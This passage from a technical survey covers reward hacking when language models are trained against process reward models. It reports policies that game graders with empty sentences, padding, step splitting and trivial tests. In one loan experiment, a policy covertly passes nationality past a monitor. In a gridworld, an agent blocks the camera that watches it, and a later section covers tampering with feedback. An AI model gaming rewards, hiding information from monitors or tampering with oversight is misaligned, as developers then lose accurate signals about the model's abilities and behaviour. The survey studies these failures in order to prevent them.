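| Qwen PRM (7B) | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM (7B) | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM (7B) | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |

The newer graders reject more invalid steps but also more valid ones, and GenPRM rejects nearly half of the valid steps. The Qwen PRM accepts more than two thirds of the invalid steps here, although its scores changed sharply when numbers were altered in the other test. How well a grader tracks validity depends heavily on the kind of error.

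Accepting an invalid step usually does more harm than rejecting a valid one. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for best-of-N selection with a grader that only says yes or no. Let p be the fraction of the policy's solutions that are right and α the fraction of wrong solutions that the grader accepts. If it accepts every right solution, then as N grows the chance of selecting a right one approaches

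p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the limit is about 45%, no matter how many solutions the policy writes. A grader that rejects half of the right solutions but accepts no wrong ones imposes no such limit and only requires more samples.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each step's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1, raising an invalid step's score from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies its odds against any alternative with an unchanged score by e⁸, or about 3,000. So even if the grader rarely overrates invalid steps, the trained policy can frequently produce the ones it does overrate.

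Agrawal and colleagues reduced the bias by training a grader to rank a valid step above an invalid one that starts from the same point. Some of their invalid examples were later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. On PRMBench, the share of invalid steps the grader accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, so a policy trained against it could still find many invalid steps that it accepts. Even with better detection, penalizing visible bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it.

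### Text optimized against the grader

Edits made without regard to the score show only where a grader is weak on average. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for short texts that raise the scores of flawed solutions as much as possible. They ran the search on eight attempts at 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, then tested the resulting text on eight attempts at the 2025 problems.

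| Grader | 2024 score, no added text | 2024 score, 100 added tokens | 2025 score, no added text | 2025 score, same 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM (1.5B) | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork PRM (7B) | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen PRM (7B) | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The text that raised the small Skywork PRM's scores consisted largely of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", so "fluency detector" is a fair description of this grader. The 7B version's scores barely moved, which suggests that larger graders within a family are harder to fool this way, although sixteen solutions are a small sample.

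The Qwen PRM's resistance is harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since text that raises one step's score may lower another's. But the search ended with text that scored lower than adding no text, so the search itself may have been poor. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) raised the Qwen PRM's score for wrong solutions by padding them with confident checks, though almost only when the step scores were averaged. Reinforcement learning then produced a much simpler exploit.

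### Training on the score alone

In their last experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 AIME problems, using the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. The PRM's score was the only reward. They tracked accuracy but did not use it in training.

With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

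That sentence contains no mathematical error, so even a perfect judge of correctness would give it full marks. The exploit works because a response can avoid mistakes without solving the problem. Under the labelling scheme of Lightman and colleagues, such a step would be neutral. General language models acting as judges have a related weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes "reasoning openers", stock phrases that often lead a judge to accept a response even when nothing of substance follows them.

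The policy trained on the Skywork PRM still wrote full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues asked how much of its higher score came from style. They had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics:

- The policy before training scored 0.246 on average.
- The trained policy scored 0.641, a gain of 0.395.
- The trained policy's solutions scored 0.472 after rewording, a loss of 0.169.

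The paper attributes 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) to style. The rest, which it calls the content component, survived rewording, but nothing shows that it reflects better reasoning. It could come from anything that rewording preserves, such as the choice of steps or a claim to have checked the result. The 43% is too low if the rewording left some of the style in place, and too high if it introduced mistakes. In the earlier test, rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02, which suggests that training had made the policy's scores unusually dependent on wording. However, that test used the larger Skywork PRM, so the comparison is loose.

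A more serious limitation is that the problems were too hard for the policy, which solved only 3–4% of them. Training is most likely to favour persuasive errors on problems that the policy can't solve, and even rewarding correct answers would have given this policy little to learn from. The experiment shows that PRM scores can rise without any gain in accuracy, but not that this would happen with a policy capable of solving the problems.

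### Policies that can solve their problems

Later experiments partly address that criticism. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that already solved about 53% of their test problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. They tried three PRMs as the source of reward, with no answer key.

| Grader | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 30–40 steps |
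|---|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM (1.5B) | about 53% | 2.2% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM (7B) | about 53% | 0.0% |
| PURE-PRM (7B) | 53.1% | 0.0% |

With PURE-PRM, accuracy first rose to 55.2%. Another of their training methods, also without an answer key, brought the same model to 64.4%, so inability to solve the problems can't explain these collapses.

A poor proxy for the final answer can also make a model collapse. When Ye and colleagues rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, it ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. The reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about as much damage as a poor proxy for the steps had done.

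*PRPO* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that training on process rewards alone can collapse, but acknowledges that the proof is incomplete. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) present evidence that collapse isn't inevitable. They compared two graders with the same architecture, trained on the same solutions. One learned from the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. The other used neither human labels nor answer keys. Its training signal came from a general language model, which was given several solutions together, with "+" and "−" marks after the steps to show where the grader guessed the first errors were. The grader's guesses scored higher when the language model assigned the marks a higher probability.

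They trained three policies against each grader, with three runs per combination, and compared the results with those from training on an answer check. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks for the two policies specialized in math.

| Policy | Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Answer check | 80.1% | 35.9% | 41.8% |
| | Grader with human labels | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
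| | Grader without labels | 82.9% | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Answer check | 70.0% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| | Grader with human labels, before collapse | 74.7% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| | Grader without labels | 73.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |

The grader trained on human labels failed in under 50 iterations with the 7B policy and after several hundred with the 1.5B one. Both policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which the grader scored at about 0.65. Before that, the smaller policy had overtaken the one trained on answer checks, so its performance rose and then fell, as in the overoptimization curves for whole responses. Stopping earlier would have kept the gains, but a developer would have needed a measure other than the grader's score to know when to stop.

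With the grader trained without labels, both of these policies completed all 532 iterations and showed no sign of reward hacking. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that strong training on a step score must fail, but it covers only limited training and policies of at most 7 billion parameters.

Unusual skill at finding errors doesn't explain why the grader remained reliable in training. Its F1 scores on ProcessBench average about 48, against 73.5 for the Qwen PRM that rewarded an empty sentence. The training set-ups differed, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary solutions is a weak predictor of whether a grader will remain reliable in training.

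The third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both graders. Against the one with human labels, it collapsed to empty responses after about 30 iterations. Against the other, it learned after about 100 iterations to write a single correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3. The grader gave this response a score of 0.99. Like the empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the response was correct but didn't solve the problem.

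To find out why the two graders failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another with the ordinary supervised method, but used labels from the unsupervised grader instead of human labels. When trained against this grader, Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to write empty responses, which suggests that the pattern of labels, more than the training method, determines which exploit a policy learns. The model still exploited the grader by writing the entire solution as a single long step.

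## How the rule for combining step scores creates exploits

A grader could judge every step correctly and still reward bad solutions, because training maximizes the number that the aggregation rule computes from the step scores. For example, the step "2 + 2 = 4" is valid in any solution, so a rule that adds up scores rewards the policy every time it writes that step.

There are five common rules:

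- The sum adds all the step scores.
- The mean divides the sum by the number of steps.
- The minimum keeps the lowest step score.
- The last-score rule keeps only the score of the final step.
- The difference rule rewards each step with its score minus the previous one, then adds up the results.

The rules for combining step scores can be compared on three invented responses to the same problem. The correct solution has four steps, each scored 0.9. The padded solution is wrong, with twelve trivial steps scored 0.95 each and one bad step scored 0.1. The empty response is a single harmless sentence scored 0.99, like the one that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write. For the difference rule, suppose the grader gives the problem alone a score of 0.5.

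| Rule | Correct | Padded and wrong | Empty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.60 | 11.50 | 0.99 | Padded |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 | Empty |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 | Empty |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.10 or 0.95 | 0.99 | Empty |
| Difference | 0.40 | −0.40 or 0.45 | 0.49 | Empty |

In cells with two numbers, the first applies if the bad step comes last and the second if a trivial step follows it. Adding one sentence after the mistake is enough for the flawed solution to outscore the correct one, unless the grader also marks down every step after an error.

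None of these rules gives the correct solution the highest score. The mean scores the padded solution only slightly below the correct one, and would score it higher if it had 17 trivial steps instead of 12. Even so, *rePIRL* (2026), a method for learning a PRM from expert solutions, averages step rewards to mitigate reward hacking. Under the minimum, the padded solution scores below the correct one however much padding it has, but every additional step is another chance of a low score, so this rule favours short responses. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used, also favours short responses, giving the correct solution 0.66 and the empty response 0.99.

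### Padding under a sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a real counterpart to the padded solution in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for the sum of step scores from a PRM trained on hard rollout labels. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set.

| Reward | Accuracy |
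|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and ORM score | 30.6% |
| Answer check and sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Answer check and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer check and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer check and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure is from the first pass through the training problems, because performance degraded further later. Normalizing the step scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

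When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers." and "Establish formula.", which the PRM scored between 0.96 and 0.98. It then wrote more than a hundred further steps, and the total reward reached 146.42, while a correct answer was worth only 5. The PRM correctly gave some of the last steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but because the step scores were summed, any score above zero still increased the total.

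Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested two familiar remedies on correct solutions with added repetitions. With a fixed penalty per step, repeating a step or adding nonsense at the end still raised the reward substantially. Dividing the reward by length failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

Their own remedies, Clip and Delta, limit the total. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

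step reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, the correct, padded and empty responses get 0, −0.8 and 0. Padding no longer raises the reward, but the empty response ties with the correct one, and only the answer check separates them.

Delta rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. It ignores the PRM's score for the last step, which is rewarded by the answer check instead. In a solution with at least two steps, everything cancels except the first step's score, so the step total can't exceed 1 however long the solution is. If a correct answer is worth 5, the policy can't gain by raising its step total at the expense of more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

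Clip and Delta together removed the damage caused by the step scores, but the scores then improved on the answer check alone by less than one percentage point.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem in the 1990s, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle and gave it a bonus for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles because it gained reward when approaching the goal and lost nothing when moving away.

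Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that can't cause this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the problem and the steps so far. Moving from state s to state s′ earns the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 1, each step simply earns the change in potential. A loop that ends where it began therefore earns nothing, as Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

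Suppose the potential is 0.5 for the bare problem, then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 after the first three steps, and 0 once the solution is finished. Each step earns the change in potential, so the four steps earn +0.1, +0.1, +0.2 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. The sum is telescoping, which means every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Adding twenty trivial steps before the last one would leave the total at −0.5, because their potentials would cancel too.

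Every solution to this problem gets the same −0.5, so only the original reward can make one solution better than another. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, proves that the additional rewards always sum to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting potential, which the policy can't influence.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems that use language models to design rewards, therefore lack the guarantee. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delay their completion, and even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempts score highest.

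### When the potential is a trained model

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any potential, even one that changes during training, as long as finished states have a potential of zero. A PRM's score could therefore serve as the potential even if it is inaccurate.

But the guarantee covers only the original reward. If the PRM is the only source of reward, shaping gives every solution the same total, so the total no longer favours correct ones. A developer could keep the PRM's score for the finished solution instead of setting it to zero, but the total would then be that score minus a constant, and training would maximize the score even where it is wrong.

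The cancellation can also fail in practice. If a language model supplies the potential and rates the same partial solution 0.7 on one reading and 0.6 on the next, a difference of 0.1 remains. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* warns that the method is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the model's scores are malformed or out of range. *TACO* normalizes rewards within a group of solutions, as the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* does, and acknowledges that it loses the exact guarantee as a result.

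Finally, the guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Wiewiora proved that in Q-learning, where the learner keeps an estimate of each action's value, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A bad potential is therefore like a bad first guess, which experience eventually corrects. But correcting it can take a long time, and developers often train language models for only a few hundred updates.

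Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves the first step's score in the total, and the policy chooses the first step. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (2026), Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues examined how much such leftover terms matter. They took about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labelled 1 or −1, and checked which solutions to each question had the highest total reward. They did not train a policy.

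| Step reward | Top total, wrong answer | Right answer, but not top total |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of labels | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Two optimality-preserving methods | 0% | 0% |

When step scores were summed, 7.4% of solutions had the top total and a right answer, and about 30% of the solutions with the top total were wrong. Forbes and colleagues say that summing encourages long, plausible reasoning that doesn't lead to the right answer.

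They count the 13.5% against Delta, but some of these cases are probably harmless. Very few correct solutions lost under Delta, so many of the wrong solutions that won may belong to questions with no correct solution in the dataset. The two methods that scored 0% will always score 0% because of how they are defined. One subtracts a solution's average step reward from each of its steps, so the step rewards always sum to zero. The test confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how a policy trained this way would behave.

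### Replacing the sum with the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute most reward hacking with PRMs to summing the step scores. They trained a PRM, PURE-PRM, on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, and its F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench was the highest they knew of. Ye and colleagues later used PURE-PRM to train a policy, which collapsed.

Step scores can be negative. In one training example, the policy planned for three steps and then made errors in a six-step solution. Adding each step's score to all later scores gave +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the planning steps, but −1.07 for the first error. Training on these sums makes planning more likely and solving less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving the problem.

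Under their minimum rule, every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero. They implement a smoothed version that gives low scores more weight. In the same example, all nine numbers become negative, and the lowest is at the first error. A check of the final answer would also have made every step less likely, because that answer was wrong.

They compared the two rules using the same grader:

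| Rule | Problems with an answer check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | None | Collapse at training step 25 |
| Sum | 10% | Collapse at training step 25 |
| Minimum | None | Reward hacking from training step 270 |
| Minimum | 10% | Stable training |

The paper reports that the best saved versions of the policy from the last two runs averaged 49.3% with the PRM alone and 53.3% with the combined method on five benchmarks, against 48.3% for a policy trained with answer checks on every problem. However, the five results behind the 49.3% average 48.3%, so the PRM alone only matched the answer checks. The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two policies scored 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three policies average between 45% and 46%.

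After step 270, the policy trained on the minimum step score without answer checks wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so the score can't reflect that the response ends there. Two of Gadetsky and colleagues' policies showed no sign of reward hacking, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in calling it inevitable when a PRM is the only reward.

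Adding some answer checks didn't always keep training stable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run with a general-purpose model, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions that a repetition detector caught didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

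### Splitting and merging steps

A policy usually decides where one step ends and the next begins, so it can also exploit any rule that counts steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed this with graders that write a verdict on every step and then one on the whole solution. They tried four ways of turning the verdicts into rewards, and each led to an exploit when they left out a safeguard or, in the second row, even with format rules in place:

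| Reward | Exploit |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict, without format rules | Appending an unrelated problem that the policy can solve |
| 60% overall verdict, 40% fraction of steps judged correct | Splitting steps |
| Overall verdict, applied only to steps whose own verdict agrees with it, without step penalties | Splitting steps |
| Overall verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps, without step penalties | Writing the solution as one step |

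The reward in the first exploit ignores the step verdicts, so aggregation did not cause it. In one example, the policy was asked how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward of 1.0. With the two graders that judged steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50–100 training steps, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The run with an ORM that gave only the overall verdict progressed smoothly until about training step 400, then collapsed.

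Rahman and colleagues closed this exploit by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With that rule, a policy trained on their best grader's overall verdict averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on answer checks.

Splitting a solution into more steps raises the fraction of correct steps without improving the solution. On one problem, the policy used 19 steps early in training and 39 later, and both solutions reached the same answer. If each had contained one bad step, the fraction of correct steps would have risen from 94.7% to 97.4%. At a weight of 40%, that adds only 0.011 to the reward. But training normalizes the rewards within each group of 16 solutions. When all 16 get the same overall verdict, their rewards differ only because of the step fraction, so even tiny differences in it have a large effect.

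Adding steps doesn't directly raise the reward in the third row. The number of steps still grew because the grader missed most errors in very long solutions.

Merging steps has a different cause. When each correct step is worth one divided by the number of steps, the reward is 1 for the step in a correct one-step solution and 0.1 for each step in a correct ten-step solution. Both solutions total 1, but the algorithm then subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, the single step is left with 0.9 and each of the ten steps with 0. Cheng and colleagues also saw their policy write one very long step when they subtracted an average from each step. They avoided this by calculating the average per token.

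### Repetition outside mathematics

Counting rules cause similar trouble in other tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses and critique them. A model earned a reward for choosing the better response. It could also earn a bonus for a critique that resembled a human's, but only if it had chosen correctly.

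The model's bonus for resembling the human was first based on recall, the fraction of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to make too many points, since wrong ones carried no penalty. The bonus was then based on the F1 score, which also counts the fraction of the model's points that match the human's. Late in training, the model repeated identical points, and its bonus rose while its choices got worse.

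Repetition can raise an F1 score if every copy counts as a match. If the human made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches, the model's F1 score is 0.33. If it repeats the matching point four more times, five of its eight points match, and the score rises to 0.56, above the 0.5 needed for the bonus. Wang and colleagues used a language model to measure resemblance, and they responded by telling it to check for repetition first.

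Step scores can encourage needless work even when they aren't summed. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers using software tools. A language model scored each turn, and the algorithm compared that score only with scores for the same turn in other attempts, without adding scores from later turns. The trained model still drifted into excessive reasoning and redundant tool calls, and its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks.

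The turn scores had helped early in training by encouraging the model to inspect the footage, so Zhao and colleagues kept them at first, then reduced their weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. This raised the average result to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone. On the longest type of task, the result was 0.293, compared with 0.239 when the weight stayed fixed and 0.201 for outcomes alone.

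### How much is the formula's fault?

One way to separate exploits caused by the combining rule from those caused by grading errors is to imagine a grader that always labels a step's validity correctly but doesn't assess whether the step is useful or the solution is complete.

| Exploit | Would it survive with this grader? |
|---|---|
| Trivial steps or endless planning under a sum | Yes, if the steps are valid |
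| Splitting steps to raise the fraction of correct ones | Yes |
| Merging steps when each one loses an average | Yes |
| A harmless sentence under the minimum or mean | Yes, unless the reward also requires a complete solution |
| Splitting steps so that the grader misses errors | No |
| Appending an unrelated solved problem | No, if validity includes relevance to the question |

The formula therefore causes most of the padding, splitting and merging. Two experiments support this directly, because they changed the formula and kept the grader. Clip and Delta raised the accuracy of Gao, Xu and colleagues' policy from 11.2% to 31.4%. Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking in Cheng and colleagues' experiment from training step 25 to training step 270.

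The first of these policies also had an answer check on every problem, and the second had none. With the PRM as the only reward, the policy trained about ten times as long under the better formula before it found an exploit that the formula didn't prevent. *Stop Summation* claims that summation is the main cause. That fits the early collapses well, but it doesn't explain the later ones, in which the grader gave "Thank you." a high score and nothing in the reward required the policy to solve the problem.

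## Exploits spread over several steps

Even when the grader and the aggregation rule are sound, an early step can change later steps' scores. Suppose a policy writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets one score for the tests and another for the fraction of those tests that the program passes.

| First step | Score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
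| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Every score in the table is correct. The grader scores the thorough tests higher, and the program does pass the trivial ones. But ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on the sum of its own reward and all later ones, so it favours the trivial tests. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* sums step rewards in this way.

Similar exploits are possible in written solutions. A PRM reads the earlier steps when it scores a new one, so a false claim to have verified a formula could raise the score of every later step that relies on that formula.

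*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. The empty sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write is an example. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high total reward but insufficient alone. For example, a policy might write trivial tests and then a program that passes only those tests.

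### Myopic optimization with approval

Let rᵢ be the reward for step i, T the last step and γ the discount rate. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

Myopic optimization keeps only the first term, rᵢ, which is the same as setting γ to 0. In the example, it compares 1.0 with 0.9 and favours the thorough tests.

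A purely myopic policy has no reason to prepare for anything, so MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) adds a second term:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a hand-written rule, but must judge the action without seeing its consequences. The policy can still learn long plans, but training favours only plans whose value the overseer can foresee.

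Approval resembles the bonuses in potential-based shaping, but those bonuses cancel when training adds them up over a whole solution. Under MONA, training never adds up approval across steps, so the approval doesn't cancel, and the overseer's errors affect what the policy learns.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which. An action has a control incentive on a quantity if it can affect its own training objective through that quantity. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i has a control incentive on the immediate state and reward and on all later ones. Under MONA, it has a control incentive only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, because later rewards aren't part of the action's objective and no path of arrows runs through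 them to that objective.

The theorem describes incentives, which don't fully determine behaviour. A policy could still carry out a multi-step exploit if each step towards it happened to earn high approval. There is also still an incentive to control approval, so training rewards a step for misleading the overseer.

### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

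The policy, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem, writes ten tests and then writes a program. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's main reward is the fraction of those tests it passes.

After about 500 training steps, the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had found the exploit. For a list-sorting problem, it repeated the same test ten times on an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA policy wrote a program that sorts. Over ten runs per method, the policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward in training than the MONA policies, but their programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

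The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model with normal instructions would find this exploit.

MONA's myopia also couldn't prevent a single-step exploit. In a post about the *MONA* paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the policy sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Such programs are long, so the researchers removed the incentive to write them with an ordinary patch, a penalty for length.

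**Loan decisions.** The policy must summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor penalized almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the policy's performance fell sharply. The MONA policy scored about as well as is possible using the finances alone, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

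The monitor may not have taught the policy to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them, and the policy still passed the information on covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision encouraged the policy to pass the information on, and that tendency may explain why it did so covertly.

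The policy moves around a 4 × 4 grid and earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 per move. The designers want it to deliver one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the policy can block the camera with one box and then deliver both boxes. If the intended route takes 5 moves and the exploit takes 15, the policy earns 0.95 from the intended route and 1.85 from the exploit.

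This environment is small enough to compute the best policy for any horizon, meaning the number of steps over which rewards count. The approval came from a policy that behaves as intended, with varying amounts of random noise added. The optimized policy didn't learn the exploit at a horizon of one step, but learned it increasingly often at longer horizons. Noisier approval required a longer horizon for good performance, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the exploit.

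When blocking the camera took more boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer horizons. To use this to choose a safe horizon, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, and nobody knows that for a realistic task. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the policy stopped blocking it. MONA therefore does more than keep a policy from discovering an exploit.

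### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The policy soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. Training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on the result of a later decision.

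This rules out several popular ways of producing step scores. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude rollout labels, for example, because these depend on outcomes.

They describe a range of alternatives. In the most cautious one, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, which they expect to be right in many cases, overseers predict how useful the action will be if the policy continues, without seeing what it does next. At the other extreme, overseers let the policy finish the task and use the actual rewards, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

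Better predictions don't necessarily make oversight safer. Suppose the overseer of the loan policy relied on a prediction market, in which traders bet on the reward each summary would get. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace the exact approval in the camera environment with a trained model. The first two rows below come from data the MONA researchers released, and the third comes from Heath's best run with learned approval.

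| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the policy mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes the failure to too little optimization.

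The learned approval also had an advantage that a real overseer might lack. It penalized the exploit directly, since it was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of the exploit. Part of MONA's appeal, however, is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize the exploit.

### Tampering with the feedback

The argument for judging actions separately predates MONA. In their 2022 comparison of outcome and step rewards, Uesato and colleagues applied it to tampering, which means corrupting the source of the feedback. They imagined an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction. The assistant might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and their high ratings would then reinforce the steering.

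If users instead rate each action, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. A developer could also penalize tampering directly, but only where someone can detect it, and a gradual change in a user's preferences is hard to measure.

The argument depends on myopia. If training credits an action with the ratings of later actions, it rewards the early steering again. The step-reward training in the same paper was myopic because it treated every step as a separate episode.

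Uesato and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 for the formal version. One of them, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues), describes a simulated 3D world in which the policy can tamper with its own feedback. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, so pushing a block changes the reward the policy receives.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test a training method. At each moment, the method draws two actions independently from the policy. The policy carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. Only that rating affects training.

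An invented example shows why this helps. A policy works half the time (true approval 1) and tampers the other half (true approval 0). Tampering adds 10 to the next rating.

| Action rated | Average rating if the policy also carries it out | Average rating if the policy carries out an independent action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Without decoupling, tampering is rated 9 higher than work. With decoupling, tampering still inflates the ratings, but by the same amount for both on average, so work is rated higher by its true margin of 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupling makes the average training update the same as it would be without corruption, if tampering adds the same amount to every query's rating.

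In the main experiment, the policy collects apples in a room that also contains the feedback blocks. Some methods have both Q-learning and policy-gradient versions.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
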